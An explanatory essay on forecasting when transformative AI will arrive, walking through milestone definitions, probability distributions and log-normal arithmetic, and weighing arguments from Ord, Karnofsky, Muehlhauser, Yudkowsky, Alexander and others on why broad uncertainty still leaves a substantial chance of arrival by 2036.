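# Why broad uncertainty still puts substantial probability on transformative AI within a decade

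## What is being forecast and how uncertainty about it is expressed

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but some people publish timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated threshold. Some of these forecasters think transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within a decade, meaning by the end of 2036, but still put the chance at 20% or 30%.

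The two views are compatible. Someone who gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving within the decade should expect it not to arrive, but should not be astonished if it does. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives it about a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years and reaches 50% only in 2038, which implies a probability somewhere between those figures for the end of 2036. Ord starts from how little evidence there is about dates, rather than from any special argument that AI is about to transform the world. Ord also does not treat a 20% chance as small. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it won't erupt.

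To read a figure like Ord's, one has to know which event it refers to and where the rest of the probability lies.

### The thresholds

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often turn this into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord instead requires that the AI is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. A tenfold acceleration of growth is a far more drastic change than a doubling of the rate of technological progress, so two people who both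 speak of transformative AI may mean events some years apart.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of this term also vary. OpenAI's charter defines the scope as "most economically valuable work". The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the small research group AI Futures Project, includes a stricter milestone, AI that equals or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of cognitive work.

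The same group forecasts a much narrower event, the automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define this as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition leaves out all other work, including choosing which experiments are worth running.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues carried out in 2023. It defines two more thresholds. Machines reach "high-level machine intelligence" when, without human help, they can do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. They reach "full automation of labour" when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

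| Threshold | What has to be true | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Ability in one occupation |
| AGI | AI matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work | Ability across cognitive work |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Feasibility, physical work included |
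| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Feasibility, physical work included |
| Transformative AI | The world changes on the scale of the industrial revolution | Effects on the world |

The first four rows are ordered roughly from least to most strict. An AGI could write software as well as skilled programmers, but an automated coder might exist for years while AI remained poor at law or management. High-level machine intelligence is harder than AGI because it includes physical jobs, such as wiring a house, and because the machines must be cheaper as well as better than human workers. Full automation of labour should arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence or a little sooner, since occupations consist of tasks.

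The surveyed researchers' combined forecast, however, reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. It may come from how they asked the questions. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation does not fit the question, because both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The term "high-level machine intelligence" can also mislead, because in older surveys it meant machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as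 a typical human, which is much easier than doing every task.

Transformative AI does not fit into this order because it is defined by its effects on the world. An AI well short of AGI might transform the world if it were good enough at research, and an AGI might stay inside the company that built it for some time before much changed outside. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, firms using it, and society measurably changing. These stages can be decades apart, as with electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing as a whole two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. The gaps can also be short, since companies distribute software over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both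 be right.

One person can consistently give several dates because each is for a different milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive during 2027. From the same evidence, they gave lower odds, between 35% and 65%, that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, because that milestone is harder to reach.

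None of these thresholds is sharp. Ord compares them to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see clearly from below even though they can't say which step took them into it. This makes any date imprecise by a few years, which hardly matters for a forecast spanning several decades but is a serious problem for one spanning three years.

Most published forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive if science continued without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A large war or an international ban could delay arrival, so the unconditional chance of arrival by 2036 is lower than these forecasts imply.

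### Probability over years

A timeline should be expressed as a probability distribution. The forecaster assigns a probability to each year and to "later, or never", and these add up to 100%. As an invented example, suppose that at the end of 2026 someone makes the following forecast for transformative AI:

| Period | Probability of arrival in each year | Probability for the period | Cumulative probability by its end |
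|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 2032–2036 | 2.5%, 3%, 4%, 3%, 2.5% | 15% | 25% |
| 2037–2046 | 2.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 2047–2066 | 1% | 20% | 70% |
| 2067–2106 | 0.5% | 20% | 90% |
| After 2106, or never | – | 10% | 100% |

The last column gives the cumulative probability, the chance that transformative AI has arrived by a given date. It is 25% at the end of 2036, the sum of ten yearly probabilities of at most 4% each.

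The forecast's median, the year by which arrival is 50% likely, is 2046. Its mode, the single most likely year, is 2034, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2034 is only 19.5%. Readers can easily misread a forecast by confusing the median with the mode. The average waiting time is not a useful summary because it has no finite value when "never" has some probability.

The 80% interval runs from the year with 10% cumulative probability to the year with 90%, here from 2031 to 2106, leaving a 20% chance outside it. A distribution is broad if no narrow range of years holds most of the probability. In this one, the most likely ten-year period holds 27.5%. The early tail is the years well before the median, which for this forecaster include the decade to 2036.

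The distribution is also right-skewed, with a longer tail toward later dates. The interval starts 15 years before the median and ends 60 years after it. Arrival times tend to have this shape because an event that has not yet happened cannot happen in the past, but obstacles can delay it for as long as they last.

The hazard rate is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. It equals the year's probability divided by the probability still left at the start of that year. In the invented forecast, 2037 and 2046 each have a probability of 2.5%. At the start of 2037, 75% is left, so the hazard rate is 2.5/75, or 3.3%. At the start of 2046, only 52.5% is left, so the hazard rate is 4.8%. If the hazard rate is h in every year, the chance of arrival within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. A steady 3% a year gives 26% over ten years, slightly less than the 30%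 you get by adding the yearly rates, because each year's 3% applies only to the probability still left.

Real forecasts have much the same shape. In August 2026, Eli Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 10% date is less than three years before the median, while the 90% date is more than forty years after it. Part of this long tail comes from forecasters' distrust of their own methods. In AI Futures Project's 2025 update, Lifland's model produced a median of late 2030 for the same milestone and a 90% date of 2062. Lifland then allowed for possible mistakes in the model, shortages of training data and other factors, which moved the median by less than two years, to mid-2032, and the 90% date by 23 years, to 2085.

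Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for expecting advanced AI soon, also gave a wide range of dates in a forecast reproduced by Forethought. It concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is just 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved the dates earlier, but Ord's point about the older version still holds. Ord argues that "four years", the distance to the median, conveys almost nothing of the forecast, because most listeners will take it to mean three to five years. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later, so even the most likely term is well below 50%.

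### AI at the end of 2026

The leading models write software, work for long stretches on their own and solve research problems in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites one of these, the famous Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. Progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates that the AI company Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, but Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment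 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The economy has so far changed little. Carollo and colleagues find small effects on productivity and small, mixed ones on the labour market. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres, together with the related stock-market boom, has raised American GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates exclude any gain from AI making workers more productive, and Furman regards the signs of such a gain as debatable and not large.

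## How the argument runs

The argument for giving the next ten years a sizeable share of the probability has five parts:

1. No known method fixes the date of transformative AI.
2. Informed people disagree about the date by decades.
3. A forecast should therefore be broad.
4. Nothing now known rules out the next ten years.
5. Those years therefore deserve a substantial share of the probability.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, and new facts could overturn them. For example, a forecasting method with a good record on questions like this one would refute premise 1, and an obstacle sure to last more than ten years would refute premise 4. Premise 3 is the rule of reasoning that confidence should match the evidence, so thin evidence cannot justify a narrow range of dates.

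The conclusion doesn't follow from the rest of the argument by logic alone. Transformative AI within a decade is "not ruled out" even at a probability of 0.1%, and a forecast can be very broad while putting almost no probability before 2037. To reach 10% or 20%, a forecaster has to add a claim about the next ten years in particular.

### Why a forecast should be broad

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They argued that there are strong theoretical reasons to expect such predictions to be poor, and found that the experts' dates contradicted one another. *Singularity Summit*, a blog post about Armstrong's talk on this work, concludes that everyone should widen their error bars, whatever date they favour.

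Luke Muehlhauser came to a similar view in "When Will AI Be Created?" (2013). According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a study guide, he found flaws in every available forecasting method. Surveys probably reached too many optimists, and experts are generally bad at this kind of prediction. Extrapolating computing power leaves out software, whose progress is uneven and hard to measure. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI will arrive within 30 years, or that it will take more than a hundred.

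In 2015 Muehlhauser reviewed the question again for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and summed up what anyone knew about the dates as "Very little". He also looked for the source of the experts' disagreement but didn't find it. Forecasters rarely explained their reasoning in enough detail to show where they disagreed. When Muehlhauser did change someone's mind on a point, such as the significance of past failed predictions, their date hardly changed. This suggests people didn't base their dates on the reasons they gave, which supports premise 1 but also means the dates deserve less weight.

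Muehlhauser also worried that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say "10 to 50 years" by default, because less than ten seems too soon without a clear path and more than fifty seems overconfident. The typical forecast arrival date had indeed been getting later by about a year every year, but that pattern has since broken. Forethought reports that the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 in the space of five years, so forecasters have been changing their estimates in response to something.

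Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) contains the fullest defence of premise 3. Ord thinks people should stop asking whether short or long timelines are right, and gives two reasons for holding broad ones.

One reason for broad uncertainty is disagreement among peers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as the median date for the full automation of remote work. The two events are not quite the same, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of fifteen years or more. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that nearly everyone outside it is mistaken, yet when two equals disagree, the other person is the better judge half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and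 no one person is well placed to assess all their evidence.

This reason depends on the assumption that the people who disagree are equally good judges of the question. The head of an AI company sees models that outsiders do not, but also has investors to satisfy, so it is hard to say how much weight their view should get.

Ord's other reason, which avoids that difficulty, is that the experts' own forecasts are already broad, including those of people known for expecting AI soon. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped considerably. In Epoch AI's summary of leading estimates from the same year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Someone who trusted only one of these forecasters would therefore still have a broad forecast.

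### Why breadth does not give a number

Suppose that three people accept premises 1 to 3. The first spreads the probability evenly over the next 200 years, which gives the next ten years 5%. The second spreads it evenly over 40 years, which gives them 25%. The third expects nothing for ten years and spreads the probability over the century after that, so the next ten years get zero. All three forecasts are broad. What separates them is where the spread begins and ends, and the premises are silent on both. (Whether widening a given forecast raises or lowers its early share is a further question, and the answer varies.)

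The third person's position is close to Muehlhauser's in 2015. Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for a machine that could do 95% of human occupations as well as the median worker, even if it cost up to 10,000 times as much. Splitting the remaining 30% evenly would have put a 15% chance on such a machine within ten years. Yet Muehlhauser "confidently" predicted that none would exist by then, partly by listing what AI systems still lacked and guessing the shortest path from there to human level. Muehlhauser admitted that such guesses were mostly gut feeling. The ten years ended in October 2025 without such a machine, so someone could have accepted premises 1 to 3, rejected the conclusion, and been right.

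The computer scientist Scott Aaronson held an even broader view. In a 2009 conversation with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but said that it might plausibly take thousands of years, because the "uncertainty was in the exponent". In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he wrote that he had been mistaken not to take seriously that AI might start to change civilisation within the next decade, and to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who predicted none.

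Taken literally, the phrase about the exponent implies a substantial chance in the near future. If someone gives equal probability to each tenfold range, from 1–10 years up to 1,000–10,000 years, a quarter of the probability falls within the first ten years. Few people who say "it could take thousands of years" mean to put that much probability on the next decade. Aaronson's range was enormous, but he gave the near future little probability, and the idea of being very uncertain would not have shown that this was wrong. He still knows of no principle that would have predicted in 2009 what happened.

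### Why the next ten years stay open

One defence of premise 4 comes from the history of invention. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 his team produced one. These men knew as much about their fields as anyone alive. One explanation for their mistakes is that experts estimate how long an invention will take from how hard the work is with their present tools, but the people who finish it will have better tools.

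These stories are a biased sample. People remember them because the experts were wrong, and nobody collects the cases in which an engineer said "fifty years" and it took fifty years or more. Fermi's 90% was not clearly a bad forecast, since one in ten statements made with 90% confidence should turn out false. The stories still show that "I can't see how to do it" is weak evidence that an invention is far off, because experts can say this fifty years before the invention or two years before it. That removes one reason for a very low probability but doesn't justify a high one.

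A better defence rests on the rapid growth in the computing power used to train AI. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the US Congress in 2018 that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months. Under Moore's law, the older trend in computer hardware, it would have doubled every 18 months and grown 12-fold. Brockman expected large yearly increases to continue for at least another five years. Nobody knew whether they would be enough for AGI or whether it would take a new breakthrough, so he thought it "unwise to be too confident in either direction". He gave a talk the same year titled "Can we rule out near-term AGI?"

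Brockman co-founded an organisation whose mission was AGI, so he had an interest in the answer. But his argument relies on growth as well as ignorance. If an important input is growing quickly and nobody knows how much of it AGI requires, developers might soon reach the required amount. Brockman did not say how probable this was.

### From "not ruled out" to a percentage

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016), who then led the Open Philanthropy Project, estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which means by May 2036. He also said that the conclusion does not follow directly from premise 4, because "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is not enough to show that the probability is reasonably high.

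Karnofsky added a year of investigation, much of it in conversation with three young AI researchers, including Dario Amodei. They listed core open problems, meaning kinds of reasoning that people could do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list was not obviously long. Several of the problems seemed like they might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Meanwhile, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had helped cut the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, and the same general technique was working for speech and the board game Go. Karnofsky also looked at a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. They gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because the answers seemed off the cuff.

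Karnofsky would have put the probability well below 10% if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had named lower odds. Karnofsky did give lower odds to other technologies, including a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. That field had several identifiable slow steps, such as lengthy experiments and regulatory approval.

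Readers could not check most of this. The advisers were Karnofsky's friends, not a representative sample of the field, and the list of problems was unpublished. Karnofsky was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 1%, but only fairly confident that it would give at least 10%. The case for 10% rather than 1% relied largely on those private conversations.

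In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within five years. Chappell aims to show that the danger deserves research and precautions, and 1% is enough for a danger on that scale. But it gives little support for a substantial probability of transformative AI by 2036.

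Ord's forecast gives a far higher probability. It puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, with a median of 2038. Its 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, so there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by about 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126, or never. A straight line from the five-year figure to the median would put the chance by the end of 2036 a little above 40%.

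Ord's two reasons explain why his forecast is broad, but not where it is centred. The same reasons applied in 2014, when experts also disagreed and gave wide ranges. Muehlhauser records that the median answer among the most-cited researchers then was an even chance of human-level AI by 2050, so someone following Ord's advice would have centred a broad forecast around mid-century. Ord's distribution puts so much probability on early dates because the experts' dates have since moved earlier. If experts as a group expect human-level AI too soon, Ord's forecast will be too early as well.

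### Who has to justify their number

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what to believe by default. One way to defend the conclusion is to ask skeptics for their evidence. Putting the chance of transformative AI by 2036 under 10% means being more than 90% sure that it won't arrive by then, which implies odds of more than nine to one against it. An estimate of 2% implies odds of forty-nine to one. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence if nobody can forecast the date.

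This argument works well against people who call forecasting hopeless and then act as if the chance were zero, as Aaronson admitted he had more or less done. It works less well against other opponents, because the same reasoning would give too high a probability to many other events. Most people would put Scotland's chance of winning the next football World Cup well below 10%, without any special knowledge, because many teams enter and only one wins. It is normal to give a specific, dramatic event a low probability. There must also be at least a hundred imaginable inventions that nobody can strictly rule out for the next ten years, and anyone who gave each a 10% chance would have to expect at least ten of them by 2036.

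Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) examines why some claims feel "too wild" to believe. Karnofsky suggests that there is usually a simple way of looking at such a claim that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good arguments that a new company will be the next Google, but it is one of perhaps millions of new companies. The simple view supplies a prior, a probability to start from before considering the specific evidence, and the evidence has to overcome it.

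Karnofsky considers several reasons to doubt forecasts of transformative AI. One is that excited technologists have always said it was just around the corner. Karnofsky replies by citing Muehlhauser's research into old predictions, which found only one period of excessive hope, from 1956 to 1973, after which few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. One such period is too little to establish a pattern of false alarms. Another reason for doubt is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries and does not suddenly change pace. Karnofsky replies that growth has sped up enormously over history and may do so again. That is a reason to take seriously a transformation this century, but it is weak evidence about any particular decade, and Karnofsky concedes that steady growth counts especially against forecasts of 2036 or earlier. Karnofsky nevertheless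 put the probability at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

The same dispute arose in the replies to Chappell's essay. A commenter called fergusq argued that the prior for superintelligence in any single decade is "way less than 1%", and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, of which there was almost none. Chappell answered that this decade is unusual, because progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could soon lead to superintelligence. The commenter replied that the plans for Charles Babbage's mechanical computer also made the field seem to be moving very fast in 1843, a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell responded that people at the time should probably have thought continued rapid progress more likely than in an arbitrary decade, but could still have been about 99% sure that they would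 soon hit an obstacle. Chappell also thinks the present would surely appear on a list, made at the end of history, of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence.

That is a reasonable reply to "way less than 1%", but being one of 50 or 100 such periods suggests, on its own, a chance of only 1% or 2%. David Mathers, defending Chappell's side, got similar figures another way. A 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years, divided evenly, gives each decade 2.5%, and if the next decade is only a fifth as likely as the average one, it gets 0.5%. Mathers was not sure about the 25%, and these are rough guesses about two different thresholds, but they give some idea of how strong the specific evidence must be. To reach 10%, it must multiply the odds by a little over four starting from 2.5%, or by about 22 starting from 0.5%.

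A decade without AGI would do little to show whose forecast was right. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, observed that this outcome is compatible with a forecast of 0.002%, 2%, 20% or even 60%. It would be only two and a half times as likely under the lowest of these forecasts as under the highest. If AGI did arrive within the decade, that outcome would have been 30,000 times as likely under the highest forecast as under the lowest.

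In January 2026, before most of the year's results in research mathematics, fergusq argued that the question depended on whether current AI technology is relevant to superintelligence, and that it was not. In fergusq's view, language models could not assess their own weaknesses and efficiently learn what they lacked, so their rapid progress was no evidence that superintelligence was near. Without trying to prove the opposite, Mathers asked how anyone could be almost certain about so hard a question when other well-informed people disagree. The forecast depends heavily on how certain someone is. Someone who is 80% sure that present methods lead nowhere, but gives them a 50% chance of success by 2036 if they do lead somewhere, arrives at 10%.

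## Does a wider forecast raise or lower the chance of early arrival?

A forecaster who becomes less certain about a date spreads the probability over more years. How much of it falls within the next ten depends on whether the median, the average, or the single most likely year stays fixed. Someone who says "about twenty years, but I'm very unsure" could mean any of the three, and they give very different chances of arrival by the end of 2036.

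### The arithmetic

A log-normal distribution makes the comparison easy. It is a right-skewed curve in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. Under this distribution, the chance of arrival within ten years is

P(T ≤ 10) = Φ(ln(10/median)/σ)

T is the waiting time in years, counted from the end of 2026, and the median is also in years. On a natural logarithm (ln) scale, half the median and twice the median are equally far from the median. The spread, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of ln T. Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

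If the median is 20 years, doubling the spread from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 triples the chance of arrival within ten years. The 80% interval widens from 2037–2064 to 2032–2098. Ten years is half the median, and ln(0.5) is −0.69. Dividing this by σ puts the ten-year mark 1.39 standard deviations below the centre when σ = 0.5, and 0.69 below when σ = 1. The chance of arrival by then is therefore Φ(−1.39), or 8%, with the narrower forecast and Φ(−0.69), or 24%, with the wider one.

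If the forecaster instead holds the average waiting time at 20 years, widening the forecast raises the ten-year chance even more. The mean of a log-normal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), because a few very long waits pull the average up. A wider spread makes those waits longer, so the median has to fall to keep the average at 20 years. The median drops from 17.6 years to 12.1, and the ten-year chance rises from 13% to 42%.

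The mode behaves in the opposite way. It equals the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), so it lies well before the median when the spread is large. If the forecaster keeps the mode at 20 years and raises σ from 0.5 to 1, the median moves from 25.7 years to 54.4, and the ten-year chance rises only from 3% to 4.5%. The chance peaks at 4.8% when σ is about 0.83, then declines to below 1% at σ = 2.

| What stays fixed | Median waiting time, σ = 0.5 | Median waiting time, σ = 1 | Chance within ten years, σ = 0.5 | Chance within ten years, σ = 1 |
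|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at 20 years | 20 | 20 | 8% | 24% |
| Mean at 20 years | 17.6 | 12.1 | 13% | 42% |
| Mode at 20 years | 25.7 | 54.4 | 3% | 4.5% |
| Median at 5 years | 5 | 5 | 92% | 76% |

So people who say "about twenty years, but I'm very unsure" can put the chance of transformative AI within a decade anywhere from 4.5% to 42%, even if they agree on how unsure they are.

In the last row, widening the forecast lowers the chance. When the median is five years away, a wider spread moves probability past the ten-year mark into later decades. With the median fixed, widening moves the ten-year probability toward 50%, whether it starts above or below. If the median is exactly ten years away, the probability is 50% at any spread.

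Breadth therefore affects some forecasts much more than others. With a median of 2050, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of arrival within ten years from 4% to 19%. With Ord's median of 2038, the same change increases it from 36% to 43%, so his probability for the coming decade is high mostly because his median is early. His 20% for the first five years depends much more on breadth. A log-normal forecast with a median of 12 years gives that period 19% if σ is 1 but only 4% if σ is 0.5.

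### Which forecast is the most uncertain?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) uses an invented dialogue to dispute the common assumption that a forecaster who expects AI soon should respond to doubt by moving toward later dates. Most of the dialogue criticises attempts to date AGI by comparing computers with brains, including a report for Open Philanthropy that put the median arrival date at about 2050. Near the end, Humbali, a character who represents a mistaken kind of modesty, challenges Eliezer, who speaks for Yudkowsky. Eliezer won't name a year but admits that his median seems to fall well before 2050.

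Humbali keeps asking Eliezer "what if you're wrong?" and thinks this doubt can only justify a later forecast. An early forecast puts more probability into each year, so it has lower entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. Humbali argues that the more likely Eliezer is to be wrong, the further he should move toward higher entropy, and therefore toward a later median.

Eliezer replies by imagining a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now. Its entropy is enormous, so by Humbali's standard it is extremely humble. Yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years (98.6% if the chance of arrival is the same every year). Humbali has to admit that anyone who said this would sound overconfident.

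Humbali then changes position and claims that a forecast spread over the next century, with a median 30 years away, is about as uncertain as anyone could be. On this view, spreading the forecast further would amount to saying that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and narrowing it would amount to saying that it probably will. Humbali calls this forecast the "base rate" and says that everyone should move toward it to the extent that they doubt their own views.

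But Humbali's median of 2050 is just another forecast. Eliezer has already examined and rejected the reasoning behind it, and his own range allows for error in both directions. When he asks whether he should defer to people in the street, Humbali says no, he should defer to Humbali or the people Humbali spends time with. Not knowing when AI will arrive is no reason to centre a forecast on the date a particular group happens to favour.

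Yudkowsky is right about the logic, but a more basic problem than Humbali's choice of friends is that entropy depends on the scale used for time. If someone spreads the probability evenly over the next 10,000 years, the coming decade gets 0.1%. If they instead give equal probability to each tenfold range (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, and so on), which is the literal reading of Aaronson's remark about the exponent, the coming decade gets 25%. Both forecasts are as even as possible on their own scale, so "be as uncertain as you can" is not enough to choose between them.

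Someone whose median forecast for AGI is 2080 can use the same reply to resist moving toward 2045 when the only reason given is that they might be wrong. But the reply doesn't answer Ord's argument from disagreement among peers, because Ord appeals to the judgement of other well-informed people, which is a kind of evidence. In the dialogue, Eliezer avoids that argument by denying that his critics are his equals. Few readers can say the same of everyone who disagrees with them, so they should give other forecasts some weight. Doing so moves the centre of their own forecast as well as widening the spread, and the centre can move in either direction.

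Eliezer makes one correction, shifting his dates a little later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. Unlike Humbali's question, that pattern is evidence about the direction of his errors.

### From "nobody knows" to "not soon"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes another mistake, the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He says people spent years applying it to AI timelines, treating the lack of a known date as a reason to relax. In effect, they centred their forecast on a distant date without defending that choice. Alexander points out that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

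Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects), not about when transformative AI will arrive. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee what AI will lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as fairly unlikely.

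Cowen thinks AI is already ending a long period without radical technological change, and he expects a great deal of disruption, though more good than bad. He supports research on aligning AI with human intentions and has funded some of it. His case for going ahead is largely that the old stability is ending whatever anyone does, so people may as well get something in return. That differs from arguing "we don't know, so it will be fine", but Alexander's criticism does apply to the step from "nobody can predict this" to calling extinction a "distant possibility", because Cowen never says how distant.

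Alexander tries to strengthen that step. One way is to argue that the probability should start very low because few things have ever threatened to wipe out humanity. He replies that the starting probability depends on which past events we compare AI to. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. But a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and by Alexander's count the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time.

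Another argument that uncertainty makes early arrival unlikely is that there are so many possible outcomes that each must be improbable. Alexander objects that anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the alternatives more finely. The mistake is easy to see with dates, because small chances for single years can add up to a sizeable chance for a decade.

The last candidate is that a claim without proof deserves no probability. Alexander compares this to some doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

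His own rule is that a statement you know nothing about should get 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number should justify it. This doesn't work for dates. A person who gives a 50% chance to arrival by 2031, and also to arrival by 2066, has left no chance for the 35 years in between. Widening a log-normal forecast without limit around a fixed median has the same effect, because half the probability moves to just after the present and the other half into the remote future. Nobody believes that about AI, so every usable forecast contains some view about how long such inventions take.

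### Allowing for mistakes in a model

A forecasting model may be wrong in ways its user has not noticed. A sound way to allow for this is to combine two forecasts. Someone who trusts a model 80% should take 80% of the probability it gives for transformative AI by a given date, then add 20% of the probability they would give if they learned that the model was worthless. Doubting the model therefore raises the estimate if the second probability is higher than the model's and lowers it if the second is lower.

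In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead made this kind of adjustment to a forecast for the automated coder. With Halstead's inputs, the group's model gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The chance of arrival between the two dates stayed at about 20%, so the adjustment moved about ten percentage points from the period before 2030 to the period after January 2035. This roughly doubled the chance that the automated coder would not arrive by January 2035.

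Halstead described this adjustment as a judgement, not a calculation. But the result matches giving the model 80% weight and the other 20% to a fallback forecast, which puts the chance of arrival at 20% by January 2030 and 40% by January 2035. It also follows the rule for dates after the median, since doubt lowered a high probability toward 50%. The adjustment covers only technical surprises, not regulation or war.

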